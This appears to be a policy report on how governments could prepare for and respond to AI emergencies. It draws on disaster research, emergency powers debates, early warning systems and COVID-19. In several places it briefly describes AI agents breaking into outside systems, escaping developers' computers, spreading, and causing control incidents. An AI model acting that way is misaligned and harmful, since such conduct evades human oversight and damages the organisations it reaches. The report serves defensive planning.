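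The team also asked city employees what would help them adopt a successful change. The employees ranked prioritization by senior decision-makers first, ahead of staff, training and money, and rated stronger evidence and reminders least helpful. One said evaluation work was an "extra" that became a lower priority when managers did not expect it.

This suggests that a government is more likely to keep a new AI procedure if the procedure changes a routine that staff already follow. A question about AI agents added to the form that duty officers use for cyberattacks would probably last longer than a separate form and inbox. But an existing routine can also misdirect a report, as Services Australia's did with OpenAI's warning, so it needs a new step, such as copying the report to the national AI institute whenever the answer to the AI question is yes.

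Inertia is probably a bigger obstacle before an emergency than during one. Once an AI system has disabled a payment network, city staff who had lacked senior attention may get it within the hour. But officials will no longer have the months they needed to draft legal powers or recruit experts.

### Do voters punish preparation?

Elected leaders set priorities, and they have a reason to neglect preparation if voters do not reward it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points in a county, or roughly one vote per $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

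Preparedness was nonetheless good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief. The $15 is an average across past projects, so additional projects might return less.

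They blame short-sighted voters in their paper's title, but their results suggest that voters may also have been responding to money they received themselves. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. Relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. The result may be partly specific to the United States. *Money Isn't Everything*, a preprint on Brazil, found that receiving aid after a disaster did little to increase people's trust in politicians.

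Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters care only about relief. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and did not ask people what they wanted. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would prioritize prevention and 20% relief. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023 gave similar results, so the pandemic does not seem to explain the findings.

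They also described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either disaster prevention or relief. Spending on prevention increased support for these governors 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did. Between 1990 and 2022, American voters approved 9 of 11 referendums on disaster prevention called by state legislatures (82%), compared with 75% of all referendums called by state legislatures.

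These findings are consistent if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Floods and the relief payments that follow get news coverage, but strengthening a dam usually doesn't. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, but acknowledge that their survey compared candidates whose spending voters knew about equally well. Their evidence is better on what people want, and Healy and Malhotra's is better on how people voted. The referendums are weaker evidence than they seem, because there were few of them and some followed a recent disaster.

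Politicians also seem to misjudge their voters. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed US state legislators and the public, and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. But legislators were more willing to fund relief than preparedness, according to the 2035 Initiative's brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

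None of this research covers AI. Gilens and colleagues asked about weather and disease, which most people have experienced. If their explanation is right, though, a minister who pays for an AI response team should announce it and explain what it is for. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short expects little backlash if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation that it will prevent severe losses.

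### Clearing the way before an AI emergency

Officials can remove most of the practical obstacles before an emergency. Emergency managers already have a remedy for each, although some would need changes for AI.

#### An unclear lead agency

Australia's crisis management framework lists hazards and designates a leader for each. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, argues that AI incidents do not fit any of the listed hazards. The nearest category, cyber incidents, covers events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data, so it would not include a chatbot coaching someone through making a biological weapon.

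Grundy and Sadler propose giving AI incidents their own entry in the framework. This would add to an existing document, which is the kind of change US cities were most likely to keep. The entry would also need a rule for overlaps, since an AI agent that breaks into a government website is both a cyber incident and an AI incident. For example, the cyber minister could lead the response, with the AI institute included from the first call.

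#### Missing legal powers

Governments can draft laws and orders before they need them. The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020 within a week of its introduction, partly because officials already had a draft bill for an influenza pandemic. Preparing for the wrong disease harmed other parts of the UK's response, but the draft bill still saved time.

For AI, officials could prepare short orders with blanks for the company, the systems and the duration. Grundy and Sadler list actions these orders might cover, including restricting access to a model, pausing or rolling back a service, and isolating affected systems. They add that officials need to know the side effects of restricting AI systems that essential services use. Before ordering a pause, for example, officials would need to know which hospitals depend on the model.

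#### Money

US governors can ask the president to declare an emergency before a hurricane lands. The declaration lets federal agencies send supplies and staff, using money Congress has already put in a disaster fund. But early money removes only one obstacle to acting. President Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana two days before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, and the response was still disastrous.

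A similar declaration might be possible for AI. US law defines an "emergency" broadly, as any occasion when the president decides that states need federal help to save lives or avert a catastrophe. More aid is available for a "major disaster", which means a natural catastrophe or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. A spreading AI agent could probably qualify as an emergency, but it is much less clear that it could qualify as a major disaster before it caused a fire or an explosion.

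Money that depends on one politician's signature can also come late or with conditions. CEPR, a Washington think tank critical of President Trump, accuses him of punishing states that did not vote for him and of attaching immigration requirements to disaster aid. A fund that pays out when a preset condition is met avoids some of these problems, as the UN's emergency fund did in Bangladesh, where a forecast triggered its payments.

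Cybersecurity has a closer precedent. In 2021 Congress created a $100 million response fund, which becomes available when the homeland security secretary declares that a significant cyber incident has happened or is about to happen. Congress could extend the fund to control incidents and to AI failures that don't involve a break-in.

#### Missing experts

The Emergency Management Assistance Compact lets US states borrow one another's staff. Every state has joined, and the agreement settles in advance who pays, who is liable for mistakes and whether a nurse's licence is valid in another state. The European Union has a reserve of private cybersecurity companies that it can send to help with large incidents.

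An AI version would need to settle security clearances and access to computers before an emergency. It would also have to deal with conflicts of interest, because many of the best-qualified people work for the developer whose system has failed or for its rivals. The developer's engineers could explain and operate the system, while experts with no stake in the company advise on whether to shut it down. Wasil and colleagues propose placing government auditors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. In an emergency, the government would then have someone who already knew the system and the people running it.

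#### Fear of blame

Officials can reduce the risk of a decision by choosing an action they can undo. For example, they could have four servers disconnected from the internet rather than wiped, so that the owner can reconnect them the next day with their contents intact. A minister who orders a 24-hour disconnection and makes a named person responsible for reviewing it has less to defend if the warning turns out to be wrong. This could plausibly make cautious officials quicker to act, but the surveys of emergency managers and politicians did not test it.

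An action that engineers can undo may still cause permanent harm. A hospital can switch its software back on, but patients may have missed treatment while it was off. Planners should therefore consult the people who use a system, as well as those who run it, when classifying actions as reversible or irreversible.

### The argument over emergency powers

Legal power is the most contentious of these remedies. One option is dormant authority, a power that exists in law but has no effect until officials invoke it. Supporters want it ready so that the government does not have to search for legal authority while an AI system is spreading. Opponents worry that a government might use it for other purposes.

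Grundy and Sadler's proposal belongs broadly to the first group, although they do not use the term. They argue that officials should plan how to respond before a crisis, with agreed procedures and clarity about who can authorise what. Australia's law on critical infrastructure does not treat advanced AI computing as a distinct source of risk. Grundy and Sadler want the government to review the law so that companies supplying high-end computing for AI clearly fall under its rules on risk management, information sharing and, where relevant, emergency assistance.

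The main argument for removing obstacles in advance is speed. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. A parliament that starts debating a shutdown power at that point may finish too late for the power to be useful. An unprepared government may also choose a worse response than it would have planned, such as ordering a whole data centre offline because nobody has worked out how to isolate part of it.

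In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded to such proposals by warning about how governments might use emergency powers. Many US state emergency laws date from an era of planning for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and many let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Applied to AI, these powers could bring sweeping and perhaps irreversible changes without a vote. Public fear could make declaring an AI emergency popular. Cato cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely.

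During Covid-19, Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that let governors extend an emergency indefinitely, until the state's supreme court struck it down. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 so that a declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and Kentucky and Ohio also set limits. Cato argues that these reforms were needlessly partisan because they came after governors had used the powers.

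Cato announces four reforms and describes three:

- *An objective trigger*: a governor would need verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety, or a company's internal warning that nobody independent has examined, would not be enough.
- *Legislative approval*: a declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
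- *Limits on duration and scope*: each renewal would need a new vote and fresh evidence. The law would list the tools available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

Cato says none of this would stop a governor from responding in the first hours. That is true of the 14-day limit, and of the list of tools if it includes something useful, but it is doubtful for the objective trigger. When an AI agent escapes from a developer's computers, the first evidence is likely to be the developer's logs, and Cato would not let a governor act on the company's warning alone. An independent body might take days to get access to the logs and interpret them.

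A law could avoid this delay by requiring less evidence for weaker powers and more for stronger ones. An unverified warning from a developer might justify a 72-hour order to disconnect named servers and preserve their contents. Extending the order would require an independent finding, and going beyond 14 days would require a vote. This would keep most of Cato's safeguards while allowing the limited early steps that a graded trigger makes possible.

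Cato's demand for fresh evidence at each renewal also needs adjusting. If containment works, there may be no new incidents to report, and an agent that has stopped spreading may be inactive rather than eliminated. Legislators could instead ask how much of the search for copies is complete and what would justify ending the order.

The UK's experience with Covid-19 adds a point in Cato's favour that Cato does not make. The Coronavirus Act expired after two years and required a parliamentary review every six months. But England's lockdown rules rested mainly on a public health law from 1984, so the new Act's limits did not apply to them. Even a careful AI emergency law would have the same weakness if a government could use an older, broader law instead. The limits therefore have to cover general emergency powers as well, at least when a government uses those powers against AI systems.

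The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both want the rules written before an emergency, and both object to vague powers. Grundy and Sadler want the law to cover more companies, while Cato wants it to permit fewer actions, and one law could do both. They do disagree about how much checking should come before the first order. Someone who expects an AI system to spread within hours will accept less checking than someone who mainly fears a governor invoking emergency powers on a pretext. Covid-19 is good evidence that emergency powers can outlast their justification, but little evidence of how fast an AI emergency would move.

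### Does making action cheaper make mistakes more expensive?

Removing obstacles will lead officials to act on weaker evidence and be wrong more often. Whether removing them does more harm than good depends on whose burdens it reduces.

Suppose that disconnecting a cloud company would cost its customers £20 million and, if the danger is real, prevent £100 million of harm. By the cost-loss rule, the order is worthwhile when the chance of real danger is above 20%. A minister who fears blame for the disruption may wait until the chance reaches 60%. If a new law gives the minister immunity and a simple form to sign, that threshold might fall to 5%. An order at a 10% chance would then cost £20 million to prevent £10 million of harm on average. The minister would act too readily instead of too reluctantly, because the law reduces the minister's personal risk and effort without reducing the customers'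 losses.

Suppose officials and the company have worked out how to cut off only the affected servers, and that doing so costs £1 million and prevents the same harm. The order is worthwhile above a 1% chance. At 10%, nine orders in ten would be false alarms, but all ten would cost £10 million, half as much as disconnecting the whole company once.

Planners should therefore put most of their effort into changes that make acting less burdensome for everyone, such as naming a lead agency, signing agreements with experts and designing narrow orders. Immunity and broad powers mainly help the person making the decision, so they need the checks that Cato proposes. A government could also use a pre-approved fund to compensate businesses for mistaken shutdowns. Ministers would then see the cost in their own budget, and companies would have less reason to resist an order while lawyers argued about who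 should pay. But companies might exaggerate their losses.

Compensation works less well against deliberate abuse. A government could cite an AI threat to shut down a messaging service for two days before an election, and restoring the service afterwards would not make up for the lost campaigning. Planners can make this harder by requiring the government to tell the legislature immediately which systems it has disconnected and why, and by letting a court lift the order within a day.

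## Reaching the people and organisations that must act

A minister can order one cloud company to disconnect four servers, but if an AI agent has already broken into other systems, the people who run those systems must act too. They may work for a water utility, hospital, bank or local council, or maintain free software in their spare time. Most have no contact with an AI developer or a national AI institute, and some do not use AI at all.

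### Starting from the people who receive the warning

Scientists working on early warning used to focus on predicting hazards and issuing bulletins, and paid less attention to what people did in response. But a warning can fail at any stage after the forecast, as it did at Armero, where knowing that the volcano had erupted was not enough to save the town.

A people-centred early warning system has four elements:

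1. Knowledge of the risk, including who is exposed to it.
2. Monitoring that detects the hazard.
3. Communication that people receive and understand.
4. The ability to respond, such as a shelter and a way to get there.

Global Issues' *World Meteorological Day* (2025) quotes the UN's definition of an early warning system for several hazards, which lists governments and businesses among those who should be able to act in time. Applying the approach to hospitals and banks therefore extends it only slightly.

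Argentina's weather service is an example of designing warnings around the people who receive them. According to Scolobig and colleagues, its social scientists spent about two years on workshops, surveys and interviews, and found that its warnings did not contain what emergency managers needed. The service then made the team a permanent department. It now emails emergency agencies a graphic of the day's alerts at 6am and 6pm, in a format that is easy to share on WhatsApp, which most of them use to talk to one another. It also gives them another way to reach its alerts and radar images if its website fails.

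### Coverage and the last mile

The UN Secretary-General launched Early Warnings for All in 2022 and wants it to protect everyone by the end of 2027. According to allAfrica's *From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives*, 136 countries (70%) were listed in a UN report of November 2026 as having early warning systems for several hazards, 17 more than in March 2025. Countries with more complete systems had disaster death rates 6.1 times lower than those with limited or moderate ones.

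Europa Press' *El 70% de los países tiene sistemas de alerta temprana* reports that the UN agencies describe this as a strong correlation, and it should be read only as a correlation. UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025*, the previous year's edition, found that countries with more advanced strategies for reducing disaster risk also had more complete warning systems. Some of the difference in deaths probably comes from sturdier buildings and better hospitals. The count of 136 also relies on governments' own reports.

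Bangladesh's cyclone programme is the best-known case of one country's progress. After a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in 1970, the government and the Red Crescent trained volunteers to carry warnings through coastal villages and help people to shelters. A cyclone in 1991 still killed about 140,000, and the country then built many more shelters. Cyclone Sidr killed about 3,400 people in 2007. The storms differed in strength and in where they landed, so the fall in deaths does not measure the programme's effect. But the 1991 toll suggests that warnings from volunteers do little for people who have nowhere safe to go.

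The last mile of a warning is its delivery to the people and organisations that must act on it. In August 2026, communities downstream of glacial floods in Nepal received little or no notice, according to ABC Color's *La mortalidad en los países con sistemas de alerta temprana por desastres* (2026), and more than 1,000 people died. One technical remedy is cell broadcast, which sends an alert to every phone within range of chosen masts without needing their numbers. Europa Press reports that only 38 countries had it fully working in June 2026. People can also deliver warnings in person. Before Tropical Cyclone Gezani reached Madagascar in February 2026, door-to-door visits under a Red Cross plan brought warnings and evacuation help to between 80,000 and 100,000 people.

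Critics dislike the phrase "last mile" because it puts the forecaster at the start of the journey and the people at risk at the end, as if they only had to listen. Some say "first mile" instead. Scolobig and colleagues support the substance of this criticism, writing that a system cannot become people-centred until those running it know who their audience is and what information it needs. They add that involving the public can also bring political backing and money.

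However, the phrase names a real problem. Villagers who help design a warning system can point out where phones have no signal, but someone still has to pay for a siren there. For AI, the criticism matters most now, while few alert systems exist. A government that designs its alerts with AI companies alone may not discover until the first emergency that small utilities cannot use them.

### Who the American guidance left out

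AI agents reached a varied group of outside organisations in 2026. TechRadar lists Hugging Face, Australia's Medicare portal, US State Department forms and several unnamed companies. It also lists a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious package from PyPI, a public library from which programmers download code.

The US agencies wrote their October practices for AI developers and evaluators, not for organisations like these. Under the practices, a developer cancels only the passwords and access keys it controls, so a victim has to find and cancel any others itself. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as an exchange among AI developers, researchers, governments and civil society, a list that does not include hospitals or water companies.

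The agencies made their choice because a handful of developers can prevent incidents at the source, which tens of thousands of possible victims cannot do. NIST plans to cover more uses of agents later. Until then, the four elements give a rough idea of what those further down the chain lack.

#### Knowing who is exposed

TechRadar advises companies to list every AI agent they use, who owns it, which model it runs on and what it can reach. That is sensible, but a list kept by the Philadelphia police would not have included the agent that sent them a false tip, because they did not use that agent. An organisation is exposed to outside agents if it has a public web form or installs software that other people maintain. A government can help by finding out which essential services share a supplier, because a single hospital cannot know that 40 others depend on the same model.

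#### Monitoring

The victim of an AI agent's intrusion can help detect it, because the victim's records show what actually changed, while the developer's records show what the agent tried to do. Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI realised whose agent it was. A village water company with two office staff will not do this monitoring itself, so its software supplier, its regulator or a shared service has to agree to provide it.

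#### Getting the message through

Scolobig and colleagues distinguish between professional emergency managers, people whose wider job includes an emergency role, and everybody else. A large bank resembles the first group because it has security staff on duty all night. A hospital manager resembles the second. A volunteer who maintains a software package resembles the third, and may have had no training and may not see an email until the next evening.

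Each organisation can make itself easier to find by publishing a security contact that somebody watches at weekends. Nobody watched Services Australia's inbox at weekends. Governments could also send warnings through intermediaries that people already listen to. A water regulator can reach every water company, and the site that hosts a software package can often reach its maintainer. The Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format that weather services use, lets a sender issue one warning through many channels and adapt it to different groups.

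#### Being able to respond

The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, suggests that organisations check whether their plans cover a break-in by an AI agent that a supplier is testing internally, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers. Most plans that cover hackers could cover this with a small addition. But a small victim may not be able to manage the response alone. TechRadar warns that stopping the agent is not enough, because it may have left behind working access keys, altered code or notes for other agents. A council with one IT officer would need outside help to search for these, and a reserve of experts is useful only if the council knows it may ask for their help.

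### When false information spreads faster than the warning

People who receive an alert look for confirmation, and during a crisis much of what they find may be false. In July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, England, and riots followed. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) reports that a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the lack of facts about the suspect had allowed misinformation to grow. A website called Channel3Now had published a false name for him. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that the site's owners had set it up through a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of passive income.

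Stockwell co-wrote a February 2026 report on the problem for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). The team reviewed earlier research, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident, and identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI had added to the false information. In some, chatbots misled people who were checking claims. During the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, Grok wrongly identified old footage of a Sudanese airport as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. It also told people that a genuine police video of a London protest was fake.

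AI's share of this is easy to exaggerate. Stockwell himself says that only about 4–5% of the disinformation in the 2024 European elections came from AI tools, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. False rumours also spread after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, before today's chatbots existed. The Southport inquiry's explanation would apply whoever wrote the rumours, which is a reason to put more effort into filling the information vacuum than into proving that a post was AI-generated.

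#### The proposed thresholds

Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that the CETaS team wants the UK government to agree on indicators to monitor, severity thresholds for escalating its response, and arrangements for sharing data with AI companies. A seminar summary from CREST (2026), a British centre for research on security threats, suggests tracking how many people engage with a falsehood, how fast and how widely it spreads across platforms, whether influential accounts repeat it, and whether it calls for action. Crossing a threshold could bring in the police, lead platforms to remove posts, or start emergency coordination.

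The cost-loss rule suggests different thresholds for different responses. A correction has few drawbacks, so officials can publish one early, although it may introduce the rumour to people who had not heard it. Removing posts restricts speech, so it needs stronger grounds. At first, officials should give more weight to what a post says than to how many people it has reached. A fake alert that sends people towards a chemical leak is an emergency after 50 shares, but a false claim about who built the AI system can wait.

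Someone also has to be responsible for keeping reliable information visible in a crisis. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, writes that no single UK institution has this responsibility.

#### Telling people to check

*How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the public the common advice to be patient, wait for reputable sources and compare several accounts. This helps people decide whether to share a video, but it is bad advice for responding to a tsunami warning. Someone who learns to distrust everything dramatic on a phone may spend longer seeking confirmation of a real alert before acting.

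Faster checks would ease the conflict. A government could put every genuine alert on one web page and one telephone line, and tell the public about both before any emergency. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (2025) recommends "prebunking", or showing people typical fakes, including fake official warnings, before they meet one. For AI emergencies, a prebunking campaign could also explain that a real alert will never ask for a password or a payment.

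The CETaS team also wants chatbots to warn users that their answers are unreliable while an incident is unfolding. In an AI emergency, the chatbot people consult may be the system that has failed. Official alerts should therefore not depend on any AI service to reach people, and should name the affected service if there is one.

### What an AI alert could ask people to do

A usable request is one the recipient can carry out today with the staff and equipment it has. A hospital told to "be vigilant about AI" has no specific action to take. The examples below are invented.

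| Recipient | Danger | Request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water utility | An agent has obtained logins for pump controls | Disconnect remote access, run the pumps from the site and test the water by hand |
| Hospital | An AI tool has begun leaving allergies out of patient summaries | Stop using the summaries and read the original record before prescribing |
| Bank | Criminals are imitating customers' voices to approve payments | Ring customers back on the number on file before releasing large payments |
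| Software maintainer | An agent has published a tampered version of a package | Withdraw that version, replace the publishing keys and name the last safe version |
| Local government | An agent is sending false requests through a web form | Close the form and take urgent requests by telephone |
| Public | A fake evacuation order is circulating | Stay where you are and check the official alerts page |

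Each request should also include an end point, such as a time for the next message or a test that shows the system is safe to reconnect. Without one, a utility may run its pumps by hand for weeks, or stop after a day because it has heard nothing more.

The order of the warnings matters too. If an agent is exploiting a flaw in widely used software, telling everyone at once also alerts criminals to the flaw. The maintainer and the largest users need to hear a few hours before everyone else so they can repair it, unless the agent is already spreading faster than they can work.

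### When there is nothing to do

Sometimes no protective action exists, or nobody knows of one. For example, a developer may report that thieves have taken a model, with no sign yet of what they will do with it. Mileti and Sorensen's sequence ends in a response, and people who receive a warning without a recommended response can keep searching until they find bad advice.

One option is to warn only the specialists. Scolobig and colleagues note that when confidence is low, it may still be worth taking cheap "no regrets" actions, which either reduce the need for later steps or prepare for more disruptive ones. After a theft, a bank could check its backups and a hospital could print its emergency contact list, which would both be useful even if the thieves did nothing.

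Deciding how to inform the public is harder. A loud phone alert with no instruction would frighten people and probably lead some to switch alerts off. Saying nothing could leave an information vacuum like the one after the Southport murders, especially if the story leaks. An ordinary public statement is a reasonable compromise. In it, the government can explain what has happened, what it is doing, what it does not yet know and when it will speak again. It can then save the phone alert for when people have something to do.

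Officials can also tell people that they do not need to do anything, if they have grounds for saying so and explain them. Many of the people who fled Three Mile Island lived outside the area that officials had advised to evacuate. The nearest AI equivalent may be a run on a bank. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a planning workshop in which CETaS and the think tank Demos imagined a bank run where false reports and an outage made each other worse until the financial system neared collapse. If a payment system has failed but deposits are safe, the most useful alert would tell customers that their money is still there, when they can expect to use their cards again, and how to buy food until then.

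## Responding to a crisis that builds slowly or crosses borders

An alert is useful only once officials know that something has gone wrong and who is in charge of responding. Most warning research concerns hazards where both are fairly clear. Forecasters estimate a hurricane's track and when it will make landfall, and a mayor or governor is usually responsible for ordering people to evacuate. Other dangers grow for months before anyone agrees that they are emergencies, or affect several countries at once and leave each government unsure who should respond.

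### Why slow crises get a late response

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call a crisis that builds slowly a creeping crisis. They define it as a threat to values a society shares or systems it needs to survive, one that develops over time and across places. Smaller events come before it, attention to it varies, and the authorities do too little about it. One of their examples is AIDS in the United States. Politicians did not speak of the disease for years, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

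A creeping crisis has no clear start, so officials never reach a moment when they have to decide. Households tend to procrastinate when they have no deadline. A government has far more competing business than a household, and it can keep asking for more information indefinitely.

Attention to a slow-building threat also rises and fades. Each small event draws officials' attention to itself, and Boin and colleagues warn that dealing with a symptom successfully can make people forget the threat behind it. In the Netherlands, experts warned for years that drug gangs were becoming more violent and corrupting public institutions, but politicians called for a combined response only after Derk Wiersum, a lawyer in a gang trial, was murdered outside his Amsterdam home in September 2019.

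Often nobody is responsible for a threat that builds slowly. Regulators manage agreed risks, such as unsafe bridges, and emergency services respond to disasters. *The new Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management* (Boin and Lodge, 2019) describes a zone between the two, where someone has identified a threat but it is not yet urgent. A minister who takes charge of such a threat may be blamed for it later, while one who avoids it may have left office before it becomes a disaster. A society may also knowingly tolerate a threat because people value what causes it, as with cheap antibiotics that breed resistant bacteria.

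### Why borders slow the response

A transboundary crisis crosses national, legal or sector borders, so no single authority is in charge of it. *Managing Transboundary Crises* (Ansell, Boin and Keller, 2010) applies the idea to pandemics, cyberattacks and long infrastructure failures. Such a crisis can develop quickly. When a volcano in Iceland erupted in April 2010, ash spread over Europe within a day. Each country controlled its own airspace, and the guidance was to avoid ash altogether, so regulators had not agreed how much a jet engine could safely take in. Countries began closing their airspace on 15 April, but European transport ministers did not agree on common flight zones until 19 April.

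Governments normally deal with shared problems by coordinating or by putting one body in charge. Boin (2018), in *The Transboundary Crisis*, argues that both methods work poorly in a transboundary crisis. Organisations can coordinate only if they know who else is involved and what authority each one has, and in such a crisis they have to work this out under time pressure. Putting one body in charge is legally awkward within a country and harder between countries, because governments rarely hand power to an international organisation in an emergency.

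Information also gets lost between organisations. In 2004 the US government opened a Homeland Security Operations Center, staffed by hundreds of specialists, to give an accurate picture of any crisis. When Hurricane Katrina struck a year later, reports of broken levees were lost inside the centre. Federal authorities took more than 24 hours to understand that New Orleans was under water, even though the disaster was within one country and anyone in the city could see the flooding.

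### COVID-19 from January to March 2020

The early weeks of COVID-19 posed both problems. On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alarm its rules then allowed. By then, fewer than 100 people in 18 countries outside China had tested positive, and none had died. The WHO said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases early, traced contacts and reduced social contact.

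Many governments restricted travel and did little else. From 2 February, the United States barred entry to most foreign nationals who had recently been in China. Italy stopped flights from China and declared a six-month state of emergency on 31 January. Its doctors did not discover until around 20 February that the virus was spreading locally, and the national lockdown followed on 9 March. *Contingency Planning and Early Crisis Management*, an article about Italy, treats the pandemic as a transboundary crisis because it cut across policy areas, moved fast and was hard to understand from a distance.

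Governments were slow to respond to nearby COVID-19 outbreaks. Boin and colleagues write that when the first cases appeared in one European country, others took no measures, and that the United States did not react when the WHO named Europe the new centre of the pandemic. After the first deaths on the US West Coast, New York's mayor encouraged people to keep to their routines.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up to review the response to COVID-19, concluded in May 2021 that February 2020 was a lost month. Too many countries waited to see what would happen, and many took concerted action only once cases were widespread or hospitals were filling up. The panel also thought the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, when its expert committee first met.

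In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached a similar conclusion about the UK. Its Module 2 report, on political decision-making, summed up the response as "too little, too late". The UK confirmed its first cases on 31 January 2020. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, first chaired a meeting of the government's emergency committee on the virus on 2 March, and the lockdown began on 23 March. The inquiry accepted a modelled estimate that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. It also thought that introducing milder restrictions sooner might have made a lockdown unnecessary. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, but it is hard to dispute that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths.

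Waiting for visible harm did so much damage because the number of deaths reflects how widely the virus was spreading weeks earlier. Suppose infections double every three days, and people who die do so about three weeks after catching the virus. Infections double seven times in those three weeks, so when the first deaths appear, 128 times as many people are catching the virus each day as when the first victims caught it.

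### Which step failed

In the terms of the PADM, most governments had received the warning and accepted that the outbreak in China was real, but they had not resolved the next question, whether they needed to protect themselves. The travel bans fit this reading, because a government that closes its border to one country and does little at home is treating the danger as another country's problem.

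The UK then stalled at later steps too. Its plans were for influenza, which limited the options officials had ready, and in March ministers were deciding both whether and when to act. Offices were also at different steps at the same time, with some scientists well ahead of ministers. Assigning the failure to one step is therefore an inference from the record, and neither the panel nor the inquiry used the PADM to reach its findings.

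South Korea moved through the steps faster. An outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, had killed 38 people there in 2015. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known cases of COVID-19, health officials asked medical companies to develop tests and approved the first one about a week later. Like the firms in Santa Cruz that prepared more after losing services in an earthquake, South Korea had recent experience of harm. It also differed from European countries in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much that experience mattered.

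The WHO's declaration was also a poor trigger. It had only one level, and most governments had not attached any action to it. The WHO had made five such declarations before, for swine flu, polio, Zika and two Ebola outbreaks, and none had led European governments to close schools and shops across whole countries. A minister who expected the sixth to be similar was wrong, but had precedent for thinking so. Countries have since added a higher level, a "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. That gives governments a second threshold to plan around, though they still have to decide what they will do when the WHO declares one.

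### Recognising a creeping crisis in advance

One objection is that a crisis can be recognized as creeping only after it has arrived. An event is a precursor only if something bigger follows, and a response is insufficient only if the threat turns out to be serious. Boin and colleagues concede that people who must detect these crises lack hindsight and may be looking for something they have never seen.

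In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of swine flu that had infected others on the base. Fearing a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people. No pandemic followed, and officials stopped the programme in December after some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness. If the virus had spread, historians would now describe the Fort Dix outbreak as an early warning that sensible officials noticed in time.

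Mastroianni, Capano and colleagues, in *Unpacking Creeping and Transboundary Crises*, add that almost every real case ends up with both labels, because few crises erupt without any build-up and hardly any stay within one place and one policy area. They want to split each label into its parts. "Transboundary" can mean that several authorities have to decide, or that the harm spreads from one setting to another, and the border may be between countries or between ministries. "Creeping" can mean that nobody has noticed the threat, or that everyone knows about it and nothing happens. The severity of a creeping crisis can also rise steadily or come in waves.

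The objection is right about the label but weaker against the features that make it up. Nobody in February 2020 could be sure that a catastrophe was coming, but officials could already tell that many governments would have to act and that the virus could spread between countries. Under the cost-loss rule, those facts were enough to justify cheap steps, such as buying test kits and agreeing who would share data with whom. Boin and colleagues warn that a government can quickly lose the public's trust if it takes drastic measures while the impact is uncertain.

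Officials could also test their own judgement. Once a year, they could list the slow threats that worry them, estimate the probability that each will become an emergency within a set period, such as five years, and publish the results when that period ends. They could learn as much from a list of threats that never became emergencies as from one that missed a pandemic.

### How well AI fits

Boin and colleagues adopt an earlier classification of crises by how quickly they start and end. The AI examples here are invented, except for the last, which describes the incidents of 2026 in general terms.

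| Type | Start | End | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-burning | Sudden | Quick | An agent breaks into a hospital's records and staff shut it out the same day |
| Long-shadow | Sudden | Slow | Thieves copy a model's weights, which nobody can get back |
| Cathartic | Slow | Quick | Errors in an AI benefits system build up for a year until a minister withdraws it |
| Creeping | Slow | Slow | Models become more capable while small control incidents keep occurring |

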